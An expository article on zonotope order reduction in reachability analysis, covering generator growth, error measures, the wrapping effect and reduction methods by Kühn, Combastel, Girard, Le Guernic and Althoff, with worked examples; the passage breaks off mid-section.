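# Zonotope order reduction and the over-approximation error it introduces

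## Zonotopes and why their generators multiply

A zonotope is a convex, centrally symmetric set that a computer stores as one point, the centre, and a list of vectors, the generators. In the plane, rectangles and regular hexagons are zonotopes, but triangles are not because they have no centre of symmetry. Engineers use zonotopes mostly in reachability analysis, which computes the reachable set of a system such as a car or a power grid. This set contains every state the system can be in at a given time, over all allowed initial states and disturbances. If it never includes an unsafe state, the system is safe on all of its infinitely many possible trajectories, which no amount of simulation can establish.

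Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, note that analysts can compute the exact reachable set only in rare special cases. Analysts usually compute an over-approximation instead, which is a set that contains the exact one. A safety proof that uses this larger set is still valid, but the set may include an unsafe state that the real system never enters, which causes a false alarm instead of a proof.

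Zonotopes make each step of the computation fast, but the number of generators grows as the computation continues. Tools therefore use order reduction, which replaces the zonotope with one that has fewer generators and contains the original. Except in special cases the replacement is strictly larger, so each reduction loses some accuracy to gain speed.

### The set and its two cheap operations

In n dimensions, a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ is the set

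Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 for every i }.

Each coefficient βᵢ varies independently between −1 and 1, so each point of Z is the centre plus some multiple βᵢ of each generator. The generators form the columns of the generator matrix G, which has n rows and p columns. The order of the zonotope is p/n, the number of generators per dimension. A zonotope with n linearly independent generators in n dimensions has order 1 and is called a parallelotope. An axis-aligned box is a parallelotope whose generators lie along the axes. Generators can describe a set compactly. For example, a box in 20 dimensions has 1,048,576 corners but only 20 generators.

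Most of reachability analysis consists of two operations. The first is a linear map, which multiplies every state by a matrix M. Since M(c + Σβᵢgᵢ) = Mc + Σβᵢ(Mgᵢ), the image is a zonotope with centre Mc and generators Mg₁, …, Mgₚ. The result is exact and has the same number of generators as the original.

The Minkowski sum of two sets is the set of all sums of one point from each. For zonotopes with centres c₁ and c₂ and generator matrices G₁ and G₂, it is the zonotope with centre c₁ + c₂ and generator matrix [G₁ G₂]. This result is also exact. The survey *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) reports that the number of operations needed to compute the sum is proportional to the dimension for zonotopes, but exponential in the dimension for polytopes stored by their faces. However, the sum has as many generators as the two zonotopes combined,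 and neither set operation reduces that number.

### Growth from disturbances and linearisation

In the discrete-time system xₖ₊₁ = Mxₖ + w, the disturbance w may be any point of a zonotope W with q generators. Each step applies M to the current reachable set and then takes the Minkowski sum with W, which adds q generators. If the initial set has p₀ generators, the set after k steps has p₀ + kq. For a system with six states, where the initial set and W are both boxes, the order rises by one per step and reaches 41 after 40 steps.

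After k steps, the list contains the initial generators multiplied by Mᵏ, the generators of the earliest disturbance multiplied by Mᵏ⁻¹, and so on down to those of the latest disturbance, which have not yet been multiplied by M. Each disturbance's block of generators represents its possible effect on the current state. In a stable system the old blocks shrink, so a long list tends to consist of a few large generators and many small ones, a pattern that order reduction relies on.

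Reachability analysis of a nonlinear system adds generators even when there are no disturbances. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) gives a simplified version of the usual loop. At each step, the program linearizes the dynamics at a point near the current set and computes a set E that encloses the linearization error. It then maps the current set forward with the linearized dynamics and takes the Minkowski sum with E. If E is a box, this adds n generators per step.

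The list of generators grows by a fixed amount per step, and every step has to process the whole list. Althoff and colleagues show that the time and memory for the whole run therefore grow with the square of the number of steps, so halving the time step to gain precision quadruples both. Reducing the zonotope to a fixed number of generators at every step makes this growth linear. But reduction also removes the guarantee that the Hausdorff distance between the true and computed sets shrinks in proportion to the time step. Finer steps may then not improve precision at all, because each step encloses the previous enclosure again (the wrapping effect).

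### Growth from neural networks

A neural network in the control loop adds generators much faster than a disturbance does. The networks considered here alternate affine layers with layers of ReLU functions, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), one for each neuron. An affine layer multiplies the zonotope by a weight matrix and shifts its centre by a constant vector, which is exact and adds no generators.

Suppose the input of a ReLU neuron ranges over the interval [l, u], which the program computes from the zonotope by summing the absolute values of the generators' entries for that neuron. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns its input unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. A zonotope can represent the output exactly in both cases. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is a crossing neuron (often called "unstable" in the literature). The ReLU's graph then has a kink inside the range, and in general no zonotope can represent the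 output exactly.

The standard remedy dates from 2018, when Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented the verifier DeepZ. They enclose the graph of the ReLU over [l, u] in a parallelogram with two vertical sides, at l and u, and two parallel sides of slope λ. The lower side runs through the origin, y = λx, and lies below the graph for any λ between 0 and 1. The upper side has to clear both ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). For small λ the right end is the binding one, and the parallelogram has area (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which falls as λ rises. For large λ the left end binds, and the area is λ·(−l)·(u − l), which rises with λ. The two expressions meet where the upper side passes through both ends at once, at

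λ = u/(u − l),

and this is the slope with the least area, namely −ul. The vertical distance between the two sides is then −ul/(u − l). Half of that distance is the size of the new generator:

μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), y = λx + μ + μβ_new.

The new coefficient β_new ranges from −1 to 1 like any other, and its generator has the entry μ for this neuron and 0 for every other neuron.

For l = −1 and u = 3, the slope is 3/4 = 0.75 and the new generator has size 3/8 = 0.375. The input is x = 1 + 2β₁, so the output is y = 1.125 + 1.5β₁ + 0.375β₂. Its range is −0.75 to 3, which over-approximates the ReLU by including negative values it never returns. The parallelogram has area 3, whereas using the interval from 0 to 3 for the output would give a box of area 12. The smallest convex set around the graph is a triangle of area 1.5, and *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) gives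 its upper edge the same slope, u/(u − l). A zonotope must be symmetric about its center, which a triangle is not, so the parallelogram has twice the triangle's area.

"Least area" is a limited form of optimality because it applies to one neuron at a time, in the plane of its input and output. Singh and colleagues note that minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope would take too much computation. Their formula has remained in use. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) constructs the same kind of parallelogram, and the tool in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) uses the same slope and the same new generator.

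Why go to this trouble rather than pass intervals through the network? Because the old coefficients survive. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, hidden neurons x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and an output that adds the two ReLUs. The neuron x₁ + x₂ never goes below 0, so it needs no new generator. The neuron x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1 and gets one, of size 0.25 by the formula above. Adding up gives the output 1.25 + 0.75β₁ + 0.25β₂ + 0.25β₃, with a range of 0 to 2.5. The true range is 0 to 2. Plain intervals give 0 to 3, because they forget that both neurons depend on the same x₂. (In the authors' own calculation the new generator has size 0.5, which is sound but ends at 3 as well.)

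Only crossing neurons add generators, one each. Suppose the network controls a system with six states. In each control step, the period in which the controller reads the state and holds its output, the program passes the current zonotope through the network. The resulting control enters the next state through a linear map, and the new generators join the state's list. With 50 crossing neurons per control step, 40 steps add 50 × 40 = 2,000 generators. These alone give the six-dimensional zonotope an order of about 333, before counting any generators for disturbances or linearisation error.

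Fifty is an assumption. In practice the number depends on the set, because a wider set of inputs makes more neurons cross. Singh and colleagues saw this in their running times, which they explain by the number of coefficients. On a network with 34,688 hidden units for recognising handwritten digits, the average time rose from 5 seconds to 17 as the allowed change per pixel rose from 0.1 to 0.3. A careless reduction can therefore partly defeat its own purpose, because it enlarges the set, which makes more neurons cross and the list of generators grow faster than before. It can also remove the shared coefficients that link state and control.

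Exact alternatives do not shorten the list of generators. A hybrid zonotope also allows binary generators, whose coefficients can only be −1 or 1, and linear constraints on the coefficients. The encoding in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) needs four continuous generators, one binary generator and three constraints for every ReLU in the network.

### What a long list slows down

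With 2,000 generators, multiplying a six-state zonotope by a 6 × 6 matrix takes 72,000 multiplications, which is very little computation. In a network with layers of 50 neurons, the same number of generators requires 5 million multiplications per layer, and each ReLU must also process every generator. This is still practical for a single run, but less so over thousands of steps or when a search repeats the run for many initial sets.

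Other operations scale worse. If the dynamics contain a product of two states, expanding it produces a term βᵢβⱼ for every pair of generators, and 2,000 generators make about two million pairs. Checking containment is harder still. Analysts often check whether a new reachable set lies inside an earlier one, because if it does, the system can reach no new states. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which uses zonotopes to follow a learning algorithm over many possible data sets, notes the known result that this check is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. According to *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026), an earlier polynomial-time algorithm answers the question only up to a factor that grows like √n.

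### A running example, and how to measure the error

Consider the zonotope in the plane with its centre at the origin and the generators

(4,4), (5,0), (2,3), (0,1), (1,−1).

The zonotope has five generators (order 2.5) and must be reduced to four (order 2). Deleting the short generator (0,1) would shrink the set, so a proof of safety for the smaller set would not cover the original. Two parallel generators could be merged without error by adding their lengths, but no two of these are parallel. The zonotope is a polygon with ten sides, and one with four generators has at most eight, so every valid reduction is strictly larger than the original. A reduction method must choose which generators to leave unchanged (the kept generators) and which to replace (the surplus generators).

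How much larger the replacement is than the original set depends on the measure. The interval hull, the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the set, is a crude replacement that shows how the measures differ. Its half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries in that coordinate. Here the half-widths are 4 + 5 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 12 and 4 + 0 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 9.

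The support function states how far a set extends in a direction u. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) gives the closed formula for a zonotope:

ρ_Z(u) = u·c + |u·g₁| + … + |u·gₚ|.

A zonotope extends farthest in direction u when each βᵢ is 1 or −1, whichever makes its term positive. The support-function gap of a reduced zonotope Ẑ is ρ_Ẑ(u) − ρ_Z(u). This is the most directly useful measure when the unsafe states lie beyond a known plane, because when u is a unit vector perpendicular to that plane, the gap equals the safety margin lost to the reduction. In the example, the gap between the zonotope and its interval hull is zero along either axis. In the diagonal direction (1,−1)/√2, the zonotope extends 9/√2 ≈ 6.4 and the interval hull 21/√2 ≈ 14.8, a gap of about 8.5.

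The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point of either set to the other set. For a reduction, where Ẑ contains Z, it equals the largest support-function gap over all directions of length 1:

d_H(Z, Ẑ) = max { ρ_Ẑ(u) − ρ_Z(u) : ‖u‖ = 1 }.

Wetzlinger and colleagues also give the Hausdorff distance in another form, which here equals the radius of the smallest ball whose Minkowski sum with Z covers Ẑ. In the example it is 6√2 ≈ 8.5, because the corner (12,−9) of the box lies that far from the nearest point of the zonotope, (6,−3). This worst-case figure suits a safety argument, but finding the worst direction is hard in high dimension. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019), for instance, treats order reduction as an optimisation problem and minimises an upper bound on the distance instead. The Hausdorff distance also depends on units, so expressing one state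 in millimetres instead of metres may change which reduction gives the smallest distance.

Interval-hull width is the cheapest measure. Krsmanović and colleagues compare methods by the sum of the half-widths,

‖rad(Z)‖₁ = Σₖ Σᵢ |gᵢₖ|,

where gᵢₖ is the k-th entry of gᵢ. It has an awkward blind spot. The box and the zonotope of the example both score 12 + 9 = 21, so by this measure the replacement was free. The authors acknowledge that it slightly favours methods that enclose generators in boxes. They take their readings at the final time step of a whole run, by which time later steps have had a chance to expose the loss.

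That leaves volume, perhaps the most natural measure and the hardest to compute. For a zonotope it is

V(Z) = 2ⁿ · Σ |det(gᵢ₁, …, gᵢₙ)|,

where the sum runs over all choices of n generators out of p. Geometrically, the zonotope splits into parallelotopes, one for each choice. The five generators of the example form ten pairs, whose determinants have the absolute values 20, 4, 4, 8, 15, 5, 5, 2, 5 and 1. They add up to 69, and the area is 4 × 69 = 276. The interval hull has area 24 × 18 = 432.

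Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (2017), measure tightness by the n-th root of the volume ratio,

R = (V(Ẑ)/V(Z))^(1/n).

Taking the root makes R comparable across dimensions. A set that is 10% too long in every direction has 1.21 times the volume in the plane and about 17 times the volume in 30 dimensions, but R is 1.1 in both. For the interval hull of the example, R is √(432/276) ≈ 1.25. Unlike the Hausdorff distance, R does not change with the units. However, a long thin spike can barely increase R, because it adds little volume, even though it may still reach an unsafe state.

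Volume is impractical to compute in high dimensions because it takes too many determinants. A zonotope with 100 generators in 10 dimensions requires about 1.7 × 10¹³ determinants, which would take about five hours at a billion per second. With 100 generators in 20 dimensions, the count rises to about 5.4 × 10²⁰ and the time to 17,000 years. At the same rate, the six-state control loop with its 2,000 generators would take nearly three years. Only the volume of a parallelotope is easy to compute, since it takes a single determinant.

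Researchers have worked around this in different ways. *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems*, a 2021 paper on inner approximations of zonotopes, reports volume ratios only for low dimensions. Where Kopetzki and colleagues cannot compute V(Z), they use the volume of a box around Z, so their figure can be used to rank the methods but does not measure how far any of them is from the true set. *A practical algorithm for volume estimation based on billiard trajectories* (2019) estimates the volume by random sampling. This works for zonotopes of up to 30 dimensions and order 15, but the estimated volume has its own error.

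## Boxing the small generators, 1998 to 2006

Replacing a zonotope with its interval hull introduces error only once if the computation ends there. If the computation continues from the box, the next step over-approximates a set that is already an over-approximation, and the errors can compound. The first reduction methods, from 1998 to 2005, limit this compounding by boxing only small generators. A method from 2006 avoids it entirely, but only for a restricted class of systems.

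### The wrapping effect

Suppose a system rotates every state by 45° per step, and the initial set is a square of half-width 1 centred at the origin. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it has half-width √2 ≈ 1.41. If the program replaces the set with such a box after every step, the half-width grows by a factor of √2 each time. After eight steps the true set is back to the original square, but the computed box has half-width (√2)⁸ = 16, so its area is 256 times too large.

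Smaller steps make this worse. A rotation by an angle θ between 0° and 90° enlarges the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ. For θ = 1° the factor is about 1.017, but a full turn takes 360 steps, so the box ends up about 480 times too wide. As the steps shrink, the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π) ≈ 535.

The cause is a loss of cancellation. If a box has half-widths given by the vector r, the smallest box around its image under M has half-widths |M|r, where |M| is M with every entry replaced by its absolute value. After k steps of boxing, the half-widths are |M|ᵏr, while the smallest box around the exact set has half-widths |Mᵏ|r. Positive and negative terms can cancel in Mᵏ but not in |M|ᵏ, because |M| has no negative entries.

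The wrapping effect therefore has little to do with whether the system is stable. If the system also multiplies every state by 0.8 at each step, the true square has a half-width of about 0.00013 after 40 steps. The box grows by a factor of 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13 per step and reaches a half-width of about 139. According to Kühn's *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* (1998), researchers noticed the problem as soon as interval methods appeared in the early 1960s, and it gave these methods a lasting bad reputation for dynamical systems.

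### Carrying a rotated box

One remedy is to let the box turn with the set. Rudolf Lohner developed the best-known version in his 1988 dissertation. His QR method encloses the set in a rectangular box that need not line up with the coordinate axes, and uses a QR matrix factorisation to find the box's axes. In the plane, it takes the smallest enclosing rectangle with a long side along the longest side of the current parallelogram.

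The rectangle never has to grow for the rotating square, because it turns with the square. Disturbances still cause some loss, because the program must fit each new axis-aligned disturbance box into the rotated frame. Kühn describes the resulting overestimation as linear in the number of steps for average problems, which is far better than exponential.

But he also found a simple example in which the QR method's error grows exponentially. It repeats six linear maps of the plane: a shear along the x-axis by one unit, the inverse of that shear, a stretch along the x-axis by a factor of two, a shear along the y-axis, its inverse, and the inverse of the stretch. The six maps cancel out, so the true set is unchanged after each round.

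The initial set is the square with generators (1,0) and (0,1). The first shear turns them into (1,0) and (1,1). The longer generator, (1,1), sets the direction of the enclosing rectangle, which has generators (1.5,1.5) and (0.5,−0.5). The inverse shear maps these to (0,1.5) and (1,−0.5). The longer generator is now vertical, and the enclosing rectangle has generators (1,0) and (0,2), so a shear and its inverse have doubled the height of the set. The stretch then produces a square of half-width 2. In the same way, the shear along the y-axis and its inverse double the horizontal half-width to 4, and the last map halves it to 2. After six steps the program's square has half-width 2, while the true square has half-width 1. After 1,000 steps the error factor is 2^(1000/6), or about 10⁵⁰.

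The over-approximation error remains even with a better frame for the single box. Each shear produces a parallelogram that no rectangle matches exactly, and the method can store only a rectangle.

### Kühn's cascade

Kühn's solution is to store more generators. He divides the list into m blocks of n generators, so the zonotope has order m. At each step the program multiplies all blocks by the current system matrix and adds a new box E, which covers disturbances, linearisation error and rounding. This makes m + 1 blocks, so a reduction must bring the number back to m.

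Kühn explains why a rule that always boxes the smallest block together with E fails when there are two blocks. The rule treats them alike, so as soon as one outgrows the other, the other becomes the smallest. On average the rule boxes each block every second step, and the growth is again exponential. A good reduction has to leave large blocks alone for long periods, even if it must occasionally box one of them.

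His *cascade reduction* does this by giving the blocks different roles. With two blocks, one is small and the other large, where the size of a block is the largest half-width of its interval hull. At each step the program compares the large block with E and the small block combined:

- If E and the small block together are no larger than the large block, the program boxes them into a new small block. It only multiplies the large block by the system matrix, which is exact.
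- If they are larger, the program boxes everything into one new large block and sets the small block to zero.

In a simple example, the system matrix is the identity and E always has half-width 1. The sizes of the small and large blocks after each of the first seven steps are then (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 3), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (0, 7). The program boxes the large block at steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, and the wait roughly doubles each time. It boxes the large block only nine times in 1,000 steps.

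With more than two blocks, the program looks for the largest block that E and all smaller blocks together have outgrown. It boxes that block together with everything smaller and leaves the larger blocks unchanged. Between two complete reductions, the first m − 1 blocks therefore behave exactly like a cascade with m − 1 blocks.

Kühn uses this self-similarity to prove a bound. Suppose that every E has a half-width of at most δ, and that no product of consecutive system matrices has a norm greater than some constant K. After k steps, the Hausdorff distance between the reduced zonotope and the one that the program would have computed without any reduction is then at most

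δ · c₁ · exp(c₂ · k^(1/m)),

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on k. (Kühn's statement says that they depend only on m, but K also enters them in the proof.) For m = 1, the formula allows ordinary exponential growth. For m = 2 the exponent grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and for m = 3 with the cube root.

The proof is by induction on m. The program can box the largest block only after the smaller blocks have outgrown it. By the induction hypothesis, the smaller blocks grow slowly, so they take longer to outgrow a larger block. Each complete reduction enlarges the set by at most a fixed factor, and once the set has grown by r such factors, the next complete reduction is at least a constant times r^(m−1) steps away. Summing these waits shows that r such enlargements take at least a constant times r^m steps. In k steps, r is therefore at most a constant times k^(1/m), and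 since the size of the set is exponential in r, it is at most exponential in k^(1/m).

The assumption about products of matrices covers stable systems, rotations and the six shears and stretches, but not unstable systems, whose true sets grow exponentially anyway. The theorem compares the reduced set only with the unreduced zonotope, so it does not bound the error already in E. Kühn did not know whether the theorem holds for the version of his algorithm that accounts for rounding in computer arithmetic, though that version still produces a valid enclosure.

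In his experiments the method did better than such a bound might suggest. He tested it on the six maps on which the QR method fails, with an error box of half-width 10⁻¹⁰ at every step. With m = 10, the cascade's radius grew by about 10⁻¹⁰ per step over 1,000 steps. No method can improve on this, because each step adds that much error. With m = 3, the radius jumped visibly at the few steps where the program boxed the largest block.

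The computing time per step is proportional to m, and Kühn found values from 3 to 15 typical. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, larger values soon brought no improvement because the orbit itself is unstable. A larger m tends to give a smaller set, but the new set may not lie inside the old one. On the Hénon map, a nonlinear map of the plane, the enclosure for m = 6 did not contain the one for m = 7.

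### Combastel's rule: box the shortest generators

Kühn's blocks stay together from one step to the next, whatever the lengths of their generators. In 2003, Combastel's *A State Bounding Observer Based on Zonotopes* proposed a simpler reduction that sorts the generators again each time. Combastel needed it for an observer, a program that estimates the state of a running system from measurements. Like a Kalman filter, his observer alternates between prediction and correction, but it uses guaranteed bounds instead of probabilities. Each prediction adds n generators, so Combastel placed a reduction after it.

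The user chooses a complexity parameter d, the largest number of n × n blocks that the generator matrix may have. The reduction then takes four steps:

1. If the zonotope has fewer than nd generators, add zero vectors until it has exactly nd.
2. Sort the generators from longest to shortest by their Euclidean length, ‖g‖₂ = √(g₁² + … + gₙ²), where g₁, …, gₙ are the entries of g.
3. Keep the first n(d − 2) generators unchanged.
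4. Replace the remaining 2n generators by their interval hull, which has n generators, one along each axis.

The result has n(d − 1) generators, which leaves room for the n that the next prediction adds. A larger d lets the box replace shorter generators but requires more computation. In his simulations of systems with three states, Combastel used d = 5, so the limit was 15 generators and each reduction left 12.

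The result always contains the original zonotope. The original is the Minkowski sum of the kept part and the surplus part, and the reduction only replaces the surplus part with an interval hull that contains it. Combastel gave this argument in a 2005 paper on nonlinear systems, along with a more flexible version of the rule. This version leaves a zonotope with at most nd generators unchanged. Otherwise it keeps the n(d − 1) longest generators and boxes all the others, however many there are.

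Combastel sorts generators by length because of how they determine a zonotope's edges. Each edge is parallel to a generator and, if no two generators are parallel, twice as long as that generator. Boxing the shortest generators therefore changes the shortest edges, which in a stable system usually come from old disturbances.

Kühn's theorem does not cover this rule, which does not protect large generators from frequent boxing. It relies on d being large enough that the surplus generators are small. The resulting enlargement also matters less in an observer, where each new measurement can shrink the set again, than in a reachability computation, which has no measurements and carries every enlargement forward.

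The 2003 paper mentions another of Kühn's strategies, "flush when full", in which the program lets the list fill up before reducing it. The program then boxes less often but has to box more at once.

### Girard's rule: box what is nearly a box already

Length is not the only thing that decides how much a box adds. A generator that lies along an axis can be very long, and replacing it by a box still adds nothing, because the box is the generator itself. Antoine Girard, who applied zonotopes to the reachability analysis of uncertain linear systems in 2005, used a ranking that takes this into account. As Kopetzki and colleagues state it, the program boxes the generators with the smallest values of

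‖g‖₁ − ‖g‖∞,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖g‖∞ is the largest of them. The difference is therefore the sum of all entries except the largest, again in absolute value. It is small in two cases: if all entries are small, or if one entry is large and the others are close to zero. The first case is a short generator and the second is one that nearly follows an axis.

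Girard's rule gives the generator (10, 0.1) a score of 0.1 and (1, 1) a score of 1. It boxes the long generator first because that one lies almost along the x-axis. Combastel's rule, which sorts by Euclidean length, boxes the short one first. The two procedures differ only in the ranking, and Kopetzki and colleagues list sorting by Euclidean length as a variant of the same box method. The label "Girard's method" in a paper or tool may therefore refer to either ranking, so it helps to check the formula before comparing results.

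### The two rules on the running example

The zonotope from the running example has five generators, and the reduction must leave four. In two dimensions the box has two generators, so each rule keeps two of the original generators and boxes the other three.

| Generator | Euclidean length | ‖g‖₁ − ‖g‖∞ |
|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | 5.66 | 4 |
| (5,0) | 5.00 | 0 |
| (2,3) | 3.61 | 2 |
| (1,−1) | 1.41 | 1 |
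| (0,1) | 1.00 | 0 |

Combastel's rule keeps the two longest generators, (4,4) and (5,0). In his 2003 version, this is the case d = 3, with one zero vector added to make six generators. The absolute values of the other three generators' entries sum to 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 in the first coordinate and 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 in the second, so the box has generators (3,0) and (0,5). The six pairwise determinants have absolute values 20, 12, 20, 0, 25 and 15, which sum to 92, so the area is 4 × 92 = 368.

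Girard's rule keeps the two generators with the highest scores, (4,4) and (2,3). The sums for the other three are 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the box has the generators (6,0) and (0,2). The determinants are now 4, 24, 8, 18, 4 and 12. They add up to 70, so the area is 4 × 70 = 280. The original area is 276, so Girard's rule adds about 1.4% and Combastel's adds 33%.

The results differ because Combastel's rule uses one of its two places for (5,0), which the box could have absorbed without error. Combastel's result contains two parallel generators, (5,0) and (3,0), which the program could merge into (8,0) to free a place. If the program then used that place to keep (2,3) instead of boxing it, the result would be exactly Girard's.

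| Set | Area | Hausdorff distance to the original | Half-widths of the interval hull | The same after a 45° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 276 | 0 | 12 and 9 | 6.4 and 13.4 |
| Girard's rule | 280 | 1.4 | 12 and 9 | 6.4 and 14.8 |
| Combastel's rule | 368 | 3.3 | 12 and 9 | 9.2 and 14.8 |
| Interval hull alone | 432 | 8.5 | 12 and 9 | 14.8 and 14.8 |

All four sets have the same interval hull, because boxing preserves the sum of the absolute entries in every coordinate. A user who checks only the range of each state will therefore see no loss right after the reduction. The loss appears when the system rotates the set so that other directions line up with the axes. After a 45° rotation, the sum of the two half-widths is about 7% too large with Girard's rule and 21% too large with Combastel's. A 90° rotation would show no loss, because it only swaps the axes.

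Girard's rule can give a larger area than sorting the generators by length. The generators (100,1), (2,2), (1,0) and (0,1) form a zonotope with an area of 1,216, and reducing them to three leaves only one unchanged. Girard's rule scores them 1, 2, 0 and 0, so it keeps (2,2) and boxes the rest into (101,0) and (0,2), which gives an area of 1,632. Sorting by length keeps (100,1) and gives an area of 1,248. The long generator rises by just 1 over a length of 100, but boxing it thickens the set along that whole length. Girard's rule does better by Hausdorff distance, with 2.0 against 2.8 for sorting by length. Its score reflects how far the box sticks out beyond a generator, which is closer to Hausdorff distance than to volume.

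Both rules also depend on the choice of coordinates. Changing the units of one state variable changes the lengths and scores, so the program may keep different generators. If the important generators all lie along a diagonal, an axis-aligned box fits them badly, whichever rule selects the generators to box.

### Avoiding the feedback

Ranking the generators well lowers the error each reduction introduces, but the next step still starts from the reduced set. In *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*, Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006) point out that the error can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps. They attribute this to combining two operations in each step. The Minkowski sum adds generators, which forces a reduction, and the linear map then carries the error from that reduction into all later steps. They solve the problem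 by separating the Minkowski sum from the linear map.

Let Ωₖ be the reachable set of the system xₖ₊₁ = Mxₖ + w after k steps, with w in W as before, and let ⊕ stand for the Minkowski sum. Writing out all the steps gives

Ωₖ = MᵏΩ₀ ⊕ W ⊕ MW ⊕ … ⊕ Mᵏ⁻¹W.

The program can build this sum from three sequences of sets:

- Xₖ = MXₖ₋₁, starting from X₀ = Ω₀. This is the effect of the initial set.
- Vₖ = MVₖ₋₁, starting from V₀ = W. This is the effect of a disturbance that acted k steps before the latest one.
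- Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ Vₖ₋₁, starting from S₀ = {0}. This is the accumulated effect of all disturbances.

The reachable set is Ωₖ = Xₖ ⊕ Sₖ. The program multiplies only Xₖ and Vₖ by M, and their number of generators never grows. The long list of generators is in Sₖ, which the program only extends. If W has about n generators, N steps take time proportional to Nn³ and memory proportional to Nn², whereas the time of the usual recursion grows with N².

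This version is exact and needs no reduction. To save memory, the program can box each Vₖ₋₁ before adding it to Sₖ₋₁, and box Xₖ when it reports the result. Since the interval hull of a Minkowski sum equals the sum of the interval hulls, the reported set is exactly the interval hull of Ωₖ. The program boxes a set at every step, but it never applies M to a box, so no box has to enclose an earlier one.

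The rotating square shows how much this reduces the over-approximation. The initial square has half-width 1, and each step adds a disturbance square of half-width 0.1. If the program feeds the box back, the half-width grows from r to √2·r + 0.1 at each step and reaches about 19.6 after a full turn. With the separate sequences, the initial square contributes 1 to the final half-width. Of the eight disturbance squares, the four aligned with the axes contribute 0.1 each, and the four standing on a corner contribute about 0.141 each. The total is about 1.97, the true half-width of the reachable set.

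In the experiments of Le Guernic and colleagues, boxing saved a lot of memory but little time. For 100 steps of a system with 200 states, the exact version took 136 seconds and 133 MB, and the boxed version took 131 seconds and 3.69 MB. The times are close because multiplying by M takes most of the time in both versions.

Besides boxes, the same recursion can produce enclosures that touch the exact reachable set in any direction the user chooses. If the unsafe states lie beyond a plane, the user can choose the direction perpendicular to it. The enclosure then crosses the plane only if the exact set does, so the reduction cannot cause a false alarm there.

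Earlier methods could also keep the enclosure touching the exact set in a chosen direction while using each enclosure to compute the next. If the enclosure touches the exact set in direction u, its image under M touches the exact image in direction (M⁻¹)ᵀu, so the program has to update the direction at each step. But Le Guernic and colleagues note that no reported algorithm of this kind bounded the error in diameter or volume, and that if the user follows several directions, they may all converge to the same one.

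The separation works only if M is the same at every step. A disturbance that acted j steps before the latest one then always contributes MʲW, so going from step k to step k + 1 keeps the terms W, MW, …, Mᵏ⁻¹W and adds MᵏW. If the matrices M₁, M₂ and M₃ differ, the disturbances contribute W ⊕ M₂W after two steps and W ⊕ M₃W ⊕ M₃M₂W after three. The term M₂W has disappeared, so the program cannot extend the old sum. It has to multiply the whole sum, including any box in it, by M₃. The disturbance set has to stay the same for a similar reason.

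Nonlinear systems violate both conditions. The program linearises the dynamics around the current set, so the matrix changes from step to step, and the linearisation error it adds depends on the set's size. A neural network controller also makes each step depend on the set, which determines which neurons cross and what slopes they get. In these cases the program has to continue from the reduced set, so the shape of the enclosure it chooses affects every later step.

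## Enclosures aligned with the set itself, 2010 to 2016

A parallelotope can fit a diagonal or sheared set more closely than an axis-aligned box or Lohner's rectangle, because its sides can have any n linearly independent directions. The difficulty is choosing those directions. A 2010 method searches the zonotope's own generators for the best ones. A 2016 method also uses the generators, but selects among them by a quick elimination.

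### Boxing in a skewed frame

Althoff (2010), in *Reachability Analysis and its Application to the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars*, writes n linearly independent generators as the columns of a matrix A. He then reduces the zonotope to a parallelotope in three steps:

1. Multiply every generator by A⁻¹. This turns the chosen generators into unit vectors along the axes.
2. Replace the transformed zonotope by its interval hull.
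3. Multiply the interval hull by A.

The interval hull contains the transformed zonotope, so the hull's image under A contains the original zonotope. Ordinary boxing is the special case where A is the identity matrix.

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the chosen generators and sᵢ the half-width of the interval hull in coordinate i. The result has generators s₁a₁, …, sₙaₙ and volume 2ⁿ · |det A| · s₁ · … · sₙ. Each sᵢ is at least 1, because aᵢ alone contributes 1 to it. The method therefore lengthens the chosen generators, without changing their directions, until the parallelotope they span encloses the original zonotope.

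In the running example, suppose the program chooses (5,0) and (2,3). The other three generators are

- (4,4) = 4/15 · (5,0) + 4/3 · (2,3)
- (0,1) = −2/15 · (5,0) + 1/3 · (2,3)
- (1,−1) = 1/3 · (5,0) − 1/3 · (2,3)

The absolute coefficients sum to s₁ = 26/15 ≈ 1.73 and s₂ = 3, so the parallelogram has the generators (8.67, 0) and (6, 9). Its area is 312, compared with 432 for the interval hull.

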